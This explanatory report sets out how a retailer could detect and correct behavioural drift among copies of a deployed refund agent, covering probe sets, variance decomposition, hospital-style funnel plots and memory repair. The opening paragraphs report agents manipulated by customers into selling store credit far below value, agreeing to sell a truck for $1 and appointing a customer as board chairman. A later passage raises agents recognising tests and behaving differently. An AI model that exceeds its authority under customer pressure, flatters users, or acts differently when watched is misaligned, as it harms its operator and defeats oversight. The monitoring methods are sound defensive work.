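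The report describes a case of local influence in which a customer persuaded one agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, to put a "trust" score and a "business" score for the customer in every message. Andon Labs observed that the agent then seemed to give those scores far more weight than profit. During a "happy hour", it sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, let him pay with that same credit, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the happy-hour orders. Another agent set up its own board of directors and made a trusted customer its chairman.

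These customers were unusually determined to cause trouble, and on most days people at every site tried to trick the agents several times. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would change an agent's behaviour. Andon Labs also found that all its agents, whatever the model or office, tried too hard to please, which looks more like a shared weakness than a difference between sites.

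Andon Labs later gave four radio stations the same starting prompt and a $20 budget each. Each station ran on a different company's model, according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, so the experiment did not test identical copies.

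## How could comparing sites reveal drift?

Head office could give every branch's copy of the refund agent the same test claims and compare the answers. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this with deployed language-model agents. But hospital regulators, companies that run clinical trials and engineers who check commercial AI services already compare sites that should behave alike, and the retailer could combine their methods.

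### One round of testing

1. Save a snapshot of every copy at the same moment, with its memory, files, conversation history and settings.
2. Add a reference copy, which has the launch configuration and an empty memory.
3. Give every snapshot the same probe set, and put each test claim to it several times. Restore the snapshot after each answer, so that one test claim can't affect the next.
4. Compare the branches with each other, with the reference copy, and with the answers that the reference copy gave at launch.
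5. Keep all the answers and repeat the round every month.

Head office tests snapshots, as Alisch and colleagues did with their agents, so that invented claims don't enter the branches' memories. The snapshots have to be complete, because both memory and conversation history affect a copy's behaviour.

Differences between servers can distort the comparison. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gave two small models further training on harmful medical advice and measured how their behaviour changed. Results for one unmodified model varied by up to about three percentage points between servers, so head office should run all the snapshots side by side on one server. If the branches normally use different servers, head office can run the reference copy on each to measure the server's effect separately.

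Stored responses can also make random variation look like zero. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), language models scored the same answers repeatedly. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies because the service that passed on the requests was returning saved responses.

The snapshots also need the same settings as the live copies. Kaplan trained one model on advice that was three-quarters harmful, then tested whether it would seek more power or resources than its task needed. When the model reasoned before answering, it did about as well as a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. A branch that switches off reasoning to save money could therefore behave worse than its test results suggest.

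Head office can check the whole procedure by putting the reference copy through each round twice, as if it were two branches. The true difference is zero, so any gap is noise. Kaplan did this with 40 combinations of model and settings. On the questions about power and resources, the two sets of answers typically differed by about three points. The difference was statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

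### Choosing the test claims

A random sample of recent claims from all the branches, with the customers' details changed, would show how much drift customers are likely to notice. Most of those claims are clear-cut, though, and a small drift won't change a decision that every copy makes with near certainty.

Borderline claims are more sensitive to drift. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts where a model's top two next tokens are almost equally likely, then monitors how often each appears. The method detects subtle changes in commercially hosted models at about a thirtieth of the cost of other methods. In a small pilot, Anand kept only test questions on which AI systems had received different scores, and the variance between systems rose more than a hundredfold.

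A probe set containing only borderline claims would exaggerate the drift, so head office should report results for the random sample and the borderline claims separately. A combined score can also hide drift. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits did not change, although one trait's score fell by about 18 points. Head office should also test enough claims above £200 to detect a copy that has stopped consulting its manager.

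Rewording each claim helps cover the different ways customers write, but it doesn't add evidence in proportion to the number of wordings. Kaplan wrote most questions in six ways and counted each question, not each wording, as one independent unit. By the same reasoning, 200 claims in six wordings each count as 200 independent units, not 1,200.

Agents may also recognise a test and behave differently. Kaplan had two models rate how much each question looked like a test, and found no less drift on the most test-like questions than on the others, though this doesn't rule out the problem. If every copy recognises the tests equally well, the effect will largely cancel out when head office compares branches, but the comparison will miss drift that appears only with real customers. Disguised real claims are harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, and head office can check whether a copy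 treats them as it treated similar live claims.

### Separating site, case and chance

The answers will vary for several reasons, which a simple model separates. Let X be 1 if the copy at site s approves case c on run r, and 0 if it refuses:

X(s, c, r) = μ + S(s) + C(c) + I(s, c) + e(s, c, r)

Here μ is the fleet's average approval rate, S(s) is how lenient the copy is in general, and C(c) is how strong the claim is. I(s, c) is the copy's particular leaning on that claim, and e is chance variation between runs. If these parts are independent, their variances add up:

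total variance = V(site) + V(case) + V(site × case) + V(run)

Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics from educational testing, splits scores in this way. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that rate learners' writing. Those ratings are meant to measure differences between learners, so differences between models are unwanted. Head office, however, needs to measure the differences between copies.

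Suppose the retailer tests 20 of its 40 branches on 200 claims. At launch, every copy always approves 50 of the claims, always refuses 130, and approves the other 20 half the time. The table compares this with two possible results in July.

| Source of variance | Launch | July: each copy always approves ten of the 20 borderline claims, but not the same ten | July: half the copies approve all 20 borderline claims and half refuse them all |
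|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Site | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Site × case | 0% | 12% | 11% |
| Run | 12% | 0% | 0% |

In the first July result, every branch still approves 30% of the claims, so approval rates alone would not show that the copies now disagree. In the second, half the branches approve 35% and half approve 25%, but V(site) is only 1% of the total because approval rates differ much more between strong and weak claims than between branches.

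Head office should therefore leave V(case) out when it calculates the share due to site:

site share = [V(site) + V(site × case)] / [V(site) + V(site × case) + V(run)]

This share is 0 at launch and 1 in both July results. To estimate it, head office gives each copy every claim n times. The variation between one copy's decisions on the same claim gives V(run). Head office then calculates the variance of the copies' approval rates on each claim and averages it over all the claims. This average gives V(site) + V(site × case) + V(run)/n, so subtracting V(run)/n leaves the part due to site.

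More runs make the results more reliable. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives a formula for the share of variance that reflects real differences when each score is an average of n runs:

ρ(n) = n × ρ(1) / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ(1))

If the site share is 0.2 for a single run, it is 0.56 for an average of five runs and 0.8 for an average of 16. The paper calls the single-run share the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the same term for the share due to differences between tasks, so head office could not use a high value there to judge whether its branches differ.

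More runs cannot make up for having few branches. If the copies' true leanings follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between branches is about 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate with 20 branches, and about 0.5 to 6.3 times with three. A retailer with three branches would learn more by comparing each copy with the reference copy, which doesn't require estimating the spread.

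### Twenty branches and 200 claims

Imagine first that each of the 20 branches gets its own 200 claims, drawn at random from the same large pool. If the fleet approves 30% of claims, the standard error of one branch's rate is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives limits that should contain 95% of the branches if they differ only by chance, and multiplying it by 3.09 gives limits that should contain 99.8%.

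| | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates inside the limits | 24% to 36% | 20% to 40% |
| False alarms expected per round | 1 | 0.04 |
| Chance of an alarm for a branch whose true rate is 35% | About a third | About 7% |

With monthly rounds, the narrower 95% limits would produce about 12 false alarms a year. The wider limits would produce about one every two years but would miss most moderate drift. Head office could instead act only when a branch falls outside the 95% limits in two consecutive rounds. Across 20 branches, chance alone would cause that in about one of every 20 pairs of consecutive rounds.

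*Detecting Hospital Outliers in Post-Pancreatectomy Care Using Funnel Plots* gives a real example of repeated alarms. Of 176 hospitals, six had death rates outside the 95% limits in 2015–2018, and three of those six had also been outside them in 2009–2014. The same hospitals would rarely fall outside the limits twice by chance.

Small differences between two branches take many claims to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 35% from one of 30%, each branch needs about

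(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370 independent claims

Using the same claims at every branch reduces the chance variation between branches, because no branch can have a high rate just by getting stronger claims. If 20 of the 200 claims are toss-ups and the rest are clear-cut, the standard error of a branch's rate on those claims falls from 3.2 points to 1.1, and the 95% limits narrow from 24% to 36% down to about 28% to 32%. A branch at 35%, which would go unnoticed under the old limits, would be well outside the new ones.

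The number of claims needed also depends on what head office wants to conclude. Suppose that for 5% of all claims, the Leeds copy now always approves and the Bristol copy always refuses, while for a further 10%, each copy is equally likely to approve or refuse.

| Design | Claims needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|
| Different claims at each branch | 1,370 |
| Same claims, one run each, to draw conclusions about claims in general | 310 |
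| Same claims, five runs each, to draw conclusions about claims in general | 180 |
| Same claims, one run each, to draw conclusions only about those claims | 160 |

Extra runs reduce the noise in the copies' answers, but not the noise from the choice of 200 claims. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these two kinds of noise. Its results include HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the analysis ignores that both models faced the same problems, a model that solves half of them must differ from another by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem, or averaging over many runs, reduces this threshold to about eight points, and doing both reduces it to between two and four.

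When a round finds no significant difference, head office should still state how much drift it could have missed. If the Leeds copy's rate on the shared claims is one point above Bristol's, with a standard error of 1.6 points, the 90% interval runs from about −1.6 to 3.6. This doesn't rule out a drift of up to 3.6 points, and whether that much drift matters depends on the retailer.

### Reading the results

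Several rounds together show which copies moved and whether the reference copy moved with them.

| Branches | Reference copy | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One moves away from the rest | Same answers as at launch | Something local has changed that copy, such as its users, data or notes |
| All spread out, with the same average | Same answers as at launch | The copies are diverging |
| All move together | Same answers as at launch | Common drift through the copies' memories |
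| All move together | Moves with them | The model, its host or the shared software has changed |
| None moves, but their answers are wrong by head office's standard | Same answers as at launch | All the copies have had the same fault since launch |

Comparing the branches with one another would miss the last three patterns. Even a reference copy can change if its model runs on another company's servers, because the company can replace the model without changing its name. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. A reference copy based on that model would have changed along with the fleet, and only a comparison with its answers from launch would have revealed the change.

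Between monthly rounds, head office could check the model itself for changes much more cheaply. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) requests a single token and tracks the probabilities the model gives to the possible choices for it. This can detect a single step of further training and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. It only works on hosts that report those probabilities, and it wouldn't detect a new note in a branch's memory.

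Head office needs claims with agreed correct answers to find faults that were there at launch. It may also need to pool results, because each branch might see a rare fault only once or twice. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) illustrates this with a model used in hospitals for discharge summaries, appointment notes and patient instructions. Checking each use separately finds only scattered problems, but combining the results shows that all three go wrong when the input is too long.

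Branches can also change in groups, and research on federated learning offers a way to find these groups. In federated learning, many organisations or devices train models together without sharing their raw data. *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which each site measures the error of the best available model on its latest data. If the error has risen by more than a set amount since the previous step, the site reports drift and starts a separate model. The system then merges models that represent the same change. In experiments on six combinations of dataset and drift, the method averaged 93% accuracy, compared with 90% for the best alternatives.

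An average can hide a local change. In a set of satellite images, the mix of buildings and land uses changed quickly in Africa but slowly in the world as a whole. After a major change in 2014, a model trained on images from all regions classified 48% of the African images correctly, compared with 66% elsewhere.

The data changed in these experiments, whereas the retailer is looking for changes in its agents. Head office could still use the grouping step to sort branches by their answers to the probe set. If the answers from all the branches that sell mostly phones changed in the same way, the cause would probably be something those branches share.

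### Using real decisions

Every branch already makes hundreds of real decisions, including on claims that nobody thought to test. To compare branches fairly, head office has to adjust for case mix. It works out how often the fleet usually approves each kind of claim, then calculates how many claims each branch would have approved at those rates. In the example below, the fleet approves 45% of late claims with an explanation and 15% of those without one.

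| | Leeds | Bristol |
|---|---|---|
| Late claims with an explanation | 150 | 50 |
| Late claims without one | 50 | 150 |
| Expected approvals | 75 | 45 |
| Actual approvals | 76 | 58 |
| Approval rate | 38% | 29% |
| Actual approvals divided by expected | 1.01 | 1.29 |

Bristol is the unusual branch, although Leeds has the higher approval rate. Bristol's approvals exceed the expected number by 13, or about 2.3 standard deviations, which puts it outside the 95% limits but inside the 99.8% limits.

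The adjustment depends on the quality of the records. If some customers' explanations are much more convincing than others, a yes or no in the file won't capture the difference. The copies may also write those records themselves. A copy that has become lenient might start counting "I forgot" as an explanation, which would raise its expected approvals and hide its drift.

Hospital regulators use funnel plots to compare adjusted results from sites of different sizes. David Spiegelhalter's *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004) recommends plotting each site's result against a measure of its precision, such as its number of patients. A horizontal line marks the target or average. The limits on either side are wide for small sites and narrow for large ones, which gives the plot its funnel shape and keeps small sites from standing out just because their results vary more.

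In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (2012), Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues plotted the yearly change in infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, at 168 English hospital organisations. Sixteen fell outside the 95% limits, compared with 8.4 expected by chance, and three fell outside the 99.8% limits. About half of the 16 could therefore have been false alarms.

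The English regulator also inspected a random sample of hospital organisations, in addition to those its statistics had flagged as high-risk. In 2006, the high-risk group failed 26% of the standards checked, and the random group failed 13%. Because random visits also found problems, head office could likewise review a few branches whose results look normal.

Sites often vary more than chance and the adjustment can explain, so many of them fall outside the limits. Statisticians call this overdispersion. One remedy widens the limits to

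target ± k × √(s² + τ²)

where s is the standard error from chance alone, τ is the standard deviation of the unexplained differences between sites, and k sets how strict the limits are. The correction can have a large effect. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* reports a comparison of 41 hospitals in which several were outliers before a correction for overdispersion. Afterwards, only one was worse than expected and one better.

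A regulator expects some unexplained variation between hospitals. In a fleet that started out identical, that variation, τ, is close to what head office wants to measure. If all the copies diverge and head office keeps widening the limits to match, no branch will stand out. Head office should therefore judge probe results against limits based on the noise floor at launch, and track τ over time for real decisions. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, also warns that units inside the limits can still differ systematically.

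The closest published example of monitoring one kind of AI at several sites involves software that reads chest X-rays. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a system that adds up small deviations from the expected rate of each finding and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. A running total can catch a small, persistent change that would not show up in any single month. But the system adjusted only for patients' age and sex. It also deleted raw data after 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's data too late, so they could report the software's input data and findings for only one site.

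### Looking for any unusual site

Head office may not know in advance what kind of drift to look for. Companies that run clinical trials have a similar problem, since a hospital might enter false data, misread the instructions or use a faulty thermometer. Central statistical monitoring looks for such problems by comparing each hospital with all the others on almost everything it records.

de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?*, describe a system that runs at least 500 statistical tests per site and allows for natural variation between sites. It combines the p-values into one overall p-value and gives less weight to tests that overlap. The site's inconsistency score is −log₁₀ of that value, so a score of 1.3 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. People then investigate the sites with high scores.

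The score later fell at 83% of the flagged sites in 159 trials that used the system. In two trials without it, the score fell at 56% of the sites it would have flagged. That comparison involved only 43 sites, and nobody assigned the trials at random, so other differences between the trials might explain the result. Several of the researchers work for the company that sells the software.

At the refund desk, the same approach could cover refund amounts, reply lengths, referrals to the manager and the number of new notes. It could also cover the relationships between these measures, as *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* describes for trials. Two branches might approve the same share of claims even though one decides by how late the return was and the other by how politely the customer asked.

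### Comparing whole replies

A copy can also drift in what it writes to customers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this kind of comparison to find out whether companies that host Meta's Llama models serve the published versions. They collect several replies to each prompt from the service and from a trusted reference, then calculate

D = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

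The researchers' preferred measure of similarity counts the positions at which two replies have the same token or character. To judge whether D is larger than chance would produce, a tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time. In simulations with about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case. In summer 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial services and found that 11 differed from the published models.

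Head office could compare the Leeds snapshot with the reference copy in the same way. If it compares only decisions and counts two as similar when they match, D for a single claim becomes 2(p − q)², where p and q are the two copies' approval rates. If it compares full replies instead, the test might also detect harmless differences, such as a copy that has started to greet customers by their first names. In Gao and colleagues' data, differences in text were only moderately related to differences in accuracy.

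The result also depends on the choice of prompts. Some services passed the test on Wikipedia passages but failed it on programming problems or users' instructions. A probe set about kettles could similarly miss a change in how a copy handles sofas.

Head office would probably need a language model to judge which of two replies is better. Anand found that when a judge scores each reply, its bias toward particular systems creates an error that adding test questions cannot remove. Asking the judge to choose between two replies almost eliminated that error. However, a system's replies won 8.6 percentage points more often when they came first, so head office should show the judge each pair in both orders.

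Full replies also raise a privacy problem, because a copy may mention a real customer's case when it answers a test claim. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether an attacker can recover facts that an agent has stored about a user by observing only the agent's behavior. The targets included memory services from Google and Amazon, and the attacker could make at most three requests. Branches could reduce this risk by running the tests locally and sending head office only the number of approvals for each claim. Head office could still calculate the site share and the limits from these counts, but it could not compare the replies.

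### One score for everything

Some tools for detecting drift reduce an agent's behaviour to a single number. *Agent Drift* proposes the Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures, each scaled from 0 to 1:

| Group of three measures | Weight of the group | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of responses | 0.30 | Similar meaning for similar requests, similar chains of reasoning |
| Use of tools | 0.25 | Which tools the agent chooses, and in what order |
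| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | How often agents agree |
| Limits on behaviour | 0.20 | Length of replies, how often people have to step in |

The index compares an agent's later behavior with its first 20 interactions. It is recalculated over successive windows of 50 interactions and triggers an alarm if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

The list of measures is useful, but the weights can hide a serious change. Each measure of consistency has a weight of 0.10, so if two of them fell from 1 to 0 and everything else stayed perfect, the index would be 0.80 and there would be no alarm. How often people have to step in, which the paper calls "the ultimate drift indicator", has a weight of less than 0.07. A refund agent that works alone would also have no meaningful score for coordination, which makes up a quarter of the index.

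Twenty interactions are also a weak baseline, because an approval rate of 30% measured on 20 claims has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The mix of claims can also change in later windows, which could look like drift. All the evidence for the index, including the estimate that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, comes from 847 simulated workflows. Nobody has yet shown that the alarm works on a deployed agent.

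*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a tool for coding agents that compares each user's prompt with a fixed set of texts describing good and bad behaviour. Like the Agent Stability Index, it monitors one agent at a time and does not compare it with other copies that started from the same configuration. The retailer therefore could not use either tool to find out whether only Leeds had changed or the whole fleet had.

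## Once a site stands out, how can the cause be found and corrected?

Suppose the monthly tests show that the Leeds copy approves 80% of borderline late claims, while the copies at other branches and the reference copy approve about half. Head office has to find out why, then correct the copy without losing the useful things it has learned about Leeds. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this whole process on a deployed fleet. The evidence for its parts comes from controlled experiments, simulations and theorems.

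### From the flag to the notes

Head office should first save a snapshot of the Leeds copy, because its notes may change with the next customer. It can then run four checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Compare the copy's model, instructions, settings, tools and host with those of the other branches. This includes the model that writes the notes, which may not be the one that decides claims.
2. Repeat the test with new borderline claims, because a result extreme enough to raise a flag is often partly luck.
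3. Run the copy with an empty memory.
4. Exchange memories with a typical copy, such as the one in York. The conversation history should move too, as it did in Alisch and colleagues' transplant experiment.

| Check | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Leeds has an older version of the instructions | Correct this and test again before examining the notes |
| New claims | Leeds approves about 50% | The first result was mostly chance |
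| New claims | Leeds approves about 80% again | The difference is real |
| Empty memory | Leeds still approves 80% | The cause lies outside the memory, perhaps in a setting or tool that the first check missed |
| Empty memory | Leeds approves 50% | The difference depends on the memory |
| Exchange | York approves 80% with the Leeds memory, and Leeds 50% with York's | The contents of the Leeds memory cause the difference |
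| Exchange | Leeds approves 80% with York's memory too | The Leeds software uses notes differently, for example by retrieving more of them |

If the contents of the notes are the cause, head office can remove half the notes and test again. If only one of 1,000 notes is responsible, about ten rounds of halving would find it. But several notes may support the same habit, and then removing only some of them may change nothing.

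Even a complete diagnosis doesn't show that the copy is wrong, because the copy's notes may record a good local reason for the difference, such as the faulty kettles. Someone who knows the branch and the policy has to read those notes.

### Four ways a memory goes wrong

AgingBench, the test suite by Zhu and colleagues, sorts memory failures into four kinds:

- **Compression:** the software summarises its notes and drops a detail that matters later. At the refund desk, a summary might keep "approved a late return" and lose the customer's stay in hospital.
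- **Interference:** similar notes pile up, and the agent uses the wrong one.
- **Revision:** a fact changes, but the agent still uses an old version.
- **Maintenance:** an engineer changes the system, for example by replacing the model that keeps the notes, and facts disappear.

The researchers planted facts about imaginary users in long series of conversations, then asked about them later. They completed over 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each, using six scenarios, ten memory systems and six models. The scenarios ranged from a researcher's reading to a household's budget and diet.

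In the main experiments, the researchers asked questions at ten points between sessions 8 and 50. The table shows the losses for five of the memory systems when GPT-6 Luna kept the notes and answered the questions. For the last column, they replaced the model that kept the notes with the older GPT-4o-mini at session 30 and compared the result with a run that kept the original model.

| Memory system | Facts missing at the end | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored (points) | Changed facts answered with the wrong version | Extra facts lost after the replacement (points) |
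|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the full record | 0% | 37 | 54% | No such model to replace |
| MemoryOS, which stores conversations, topic summaries and a user profile | 0% | 22 | 85% | 0 |
| Notebook that the model edits | 9% | 3 | 6% | 18 |
| Summary rewritten after every session | 56% | 21 | 13% | 24 |
| Latest session in full, with a summary of the rest | 97% | 17 | 4% | −1 |

Systems that kept everything didn't lose any facts, but they often retrieved the wrong one. The system in the last row usually had the latest value of a changed fact but lost nearly all the facts that had never changed.

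A better model improved only the work it did itself. When GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-4o-mini throughout, the share of facts missing from the notebook fell from 76% to 9%. The search system's loss from interference stayed at 37 points, because the model cannot use a passage that the search never finds. Some combinations hardly aged. A notebook kept by Claude Haiku 5.5 was missing 1% of facts at the end and gave the wrong version of 4% of the facts that had changed.

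In a 200-session test, GPT-6 Luna was much worse at counting a fact's versions than at recalling the current one, even with the whole history in its input. For facts that had been through 30 versions, it gave the current version 83% of the time but the correct number of versions only 6% of the time. If the retailer limits goodwill refunds per customer, it should keep the count in a database instead of relying on the copy's notes.

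### Finding the stage that failed

A wrong answer doesn't reveal which part of the memory system failed. To find out, Zhu and colleagues asked the same questions under three conditions:

1. The agent works normally.
2. A perfect search gives the agent every relevant entry from its own memory.
3. The agent receives the relevant passages from the original conversations, so neither its notes nor its search matters.

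In the second and third conditions, the agent also receives the competing facts, such as another person's details or an old value, and has to tell them apart. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are its accuracy in the three conditions, then

retrieval error = A₂ − A₁

writing error = A₃ − A₂

use error = 1 − A₃

An agent that scores 60%, 75% and 95% therefore loses 15 points in retrieval, 20 in writing and 5 in using what it was given. Zhu and colleagues use these figures to identify the likely fault, not to divide the causes exactly. The second condition doesn't apply when the whole memory goes into the input, because there is no search to replace.

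In one test, a user's budget app worked with ZephyrBank, while someone else's finance app worked with StarlingBank. When the user asked about their own app, six of seven memory systems answered "StarlingBank". A perfect search corrected three of them, so those needed better retrieval. The other three gave the right answer only when they received the original conversations, because their notes had lost the link between the user's app and ZephyrBank.

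At the refund desk, engineers could first give the Leeds copy all its notes on similar late returns, including the refusals. If its approval rate returns to normal, its search had been finding a one-sided selection of those notes. If the rate returns to normal only when the copy is given the original case records, the notes misdescribe the cases. If neither step works, the copy may be misusing accurate records, or its past decisions may have been unusually generous. Zhu and colleagues had an answer key, but the retailer would need claims for which head office has agreed on the right decision.

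The engineers should also test the copy by giving it claims to decide, rather than by asking it about its notes. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they replaced a direct question with a task that needed the same fact, such as drafting an email to the user's nutritionist.

### Different histories and different maintenance dates

AgingBench measures how single agents decline. It doesn't compare copies, but its results suggest how differences between them could arise.

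Each memory system worked through 18 histories with different facts and conversations. With GPT-6 Luna and the rewritten summary, the share of missing facts had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across histories. Each history had only eight tracked facts, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 18 points if losses were independent. Differences between the histories may explain some of the rest. Even so, branches with the same software could easily forget different things.

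Maintenance could make the sites differ more if it involves replacing a model. When GPT-4o-mini took over a notebook from GPT-6 Luna, the share of stored facts lost was 18 points higher than it would have been otherwise. When Luna took over from GPT-4o-mini, it was 21 points lower. But a newer model isn't always safer. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over one kind of summary from the older Haiku 4.5, the share of facts lost was 64 points higher.

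If Leeds changes its note-writing model in March and Bristol in June, different models will rewrite the two branches' memories for three months. The memories may still differ once both branches use the new model, because neither model can recover a detail that an earlier rewrite removed. Changing every branch on the same day would avoid this source of divergence, and testing before and after the change would reveal any loss common to all branches.

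These histories were synthetic, and most questions had a name or a number as the answer. The results show how facts disappear, but not how often a lost fact would change a refund decision.

### Clearing the memory or restoring an old one

The simplest remedy is to empty the Leeds copy's memory. The best evidence comes from a simulation in *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). An agent had to choose the right tool for each task and could learn from its results. At one stage the right tool changed without warning, so the agent's old notes became wrong. The table shows the agent's success during that stage, averaged over 50 runs.

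| What the software did with the memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Kept every note | 21% |
| Had no memory | 31% |
| Cleared everything after it detected failures | 80% |
| Cleared everything exactly when the stage changed | 81% |
| Retired only the notes that new results contradicted | 95% |

Outdated notes were worse than none. Clearing the memory helped a lot, because the agent could then learn the new tool, but retiring only the contradicted notes worked better. A fixed program made the agent's choices, so a language model might respond differently to the same notes.

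Clearing the Leeds memory would also remove correct local knowledge, such as the fault in the kettles. The copy would then be back at the stage when chance events affect it most, so it could drift again in another direction unless head office gave it a set of worked examples to start from.

Restoring an earlier snapshot loses only the experience gained since it was taken. This would help in a case like one that Zhu and colleagues studied, in which GPT-4o-mini deleted 86 notes from its notebook in a single update after session 24 and kept five. To find the date of such a change, head office can test the middle snapshot, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 120 daily snapshots this takes about seven rounds. Gradual drift has no single date, so head office would have to decide how much recent experience to give up.

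Neither method removes what caused the drift. If Leeds customers still reward refunds with high ratings, the copy may learn the same lesson again. Deleting one bad note can also leave others that were based on it, and these could start the error reproduction that Wang and colleagues describe. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair these notes, or on how agents behave once they start learning again. A copy that passes its tests on the day of the repair should take them again some weeks later.

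### Retiring outdated notes

Zhou and colleagues give each note a key, which identifies its subject, and a value. At the refund desk, the key might be "limit for asking the manager" and the value "£200". New evidence with the same key and value supports the note, and evidence with a different value counts against it. After s observations in favour and f against, the estimated chance that the note is still right is

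q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The software retires the note if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would act far too slowly on a note with 20 observations in its favour, which would need 49 against it. So the software also retires a note when fewer than about a third of its recent outcomes support it. Retired notes go into an archive, where an engineer can still read them.

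Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when keeping every note does more harm than having no memory:

ξη > b

ξ is the chance that the software retrieves an outdated note, η the chance that the agent follows it, and b the benefit from the notes that are still right. If the Leeds copy retrieved an outdated note for half of its late claims and followed it 80% of the time, the remaining notes would have to improve its accuracy by at least 40 points to make up for the harm.

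Retirement doesn't always make a memory worth having. In a test with changing user preferences, a version that tried out new notes before using them scored 91% overall, about the same as an agent with no memory. When a language model answered questions about facts that had been updated, retirement raised accuracy from 58% to 89%, but so did replacing each old value with the latest one. On questions that required several linked facts, the model scored only 4%.

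Notes that are only partly out of date are harder to catch. *Many Steps into One* (2026) analyses the counting rules that two memory systems, ACE and ExpeL, use to retire notes. Suppose a note's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%. By the paper's formulas, the chance that the software never retires it is at least 50% with the ACE rule and 89% with ExpeL's. "Approve late claims that come with an explanation" could easily be a note of this kind, since it gives the right answer in most cases.

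Software can also delete too much. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model reviews nearby notes whenever a new fact arrives, and keeps, rewrites or deletes each one. The model deleted facts about other subjects, which left no version of 13.3% of the facts among the retrieved notes. *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) notes that most tests check whether a system gives the latest value, and proposes also checking whether it had enough evidence to delete the old one. For example, a customer's remark that "the manager doesn't mind any more" should not be enough to delete the £200 limit.

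Before acting on a note that leads to a payment, the copy could check the note's source. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) recommends such checks because an outdated note can cause an irreversible action, and it compares their drawbacks with those of trusting the note or solving the task afresh. A check can confirm the current limit, which is in the criteria file, but not the meaning of "reasonable", which isn't defined in any file the copy has.

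### Recording where a note applies

A note should record the conditions under which its lesson holds. For example, a note about the manager's permission to skip a check should include the item, the date and the words "this claim only".

In the test with the two banks, a memory system called Mem0 had stored the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" referred to. The sentence was accurate when stored, but later looked like an answer about the user's own app. A refund note that begins "the customer was allowed" could mislead a copy in the same way.

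Better labels alone won't be enough, because Liang and colleagues found that agents also applied narrowly worded notes too broadly. For rules with serious consequences, such as the £200 limit, ordinary software could block a payment above it until the manager approves, whatever is in the copy's notes.

### Sharing lessons between branches

The retailer could let the branches learn from each other instead of correcting one memory at a time. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which each agent keeps a local memory and contributes to a shared one. In a simulated house, an agent can share how to fill and heat a kettle while keeping the kettle's location in its local memory. The software removes local details from a lesson but keeps the conditions under which it applies.

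A lesson enters the shared memory when its evidence passes a threshold. The score is a cautious estimate of the share of attempts that support it, and it is lower when there are few attempts. With n attempts in favour and none against, it is approximately

n / (n + 2.7)

One success gives a score of 0.27, below the threshold of 0.35, but two give 0.43, which is enough even if both come from the same agent. A retailer should probably require more, since two grateful customers in Leeds could otherwise change the advice to all forty branches.

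Sharing worked well in the experiment. Four agents gathered experience of household tasks, and the researchers then tested them in rooms with new layouts.

| Memory available | Success in new layouts |
|---|---|
| Local only | 89.6% |
| Shared only | 97.1% |
| Both, with entries selected for each step | 97.9% |

Adding five local and five shared entries to the input at every step scored 16 points lower than selecting them. The benefit of sharing also depended on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, the full system succeeded in 50% of tasks in new layouts, barely more than another shared-memory system's 49%.

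Liao and colleagues measured success, not whether the agents behaved more alike. Unlike refund decisions, their tasks also had a clear result. If customers everywhere reward refunds, generosity will enter the shared memory as a well-supported lesson, and the agents at every site will drift in the same direction.

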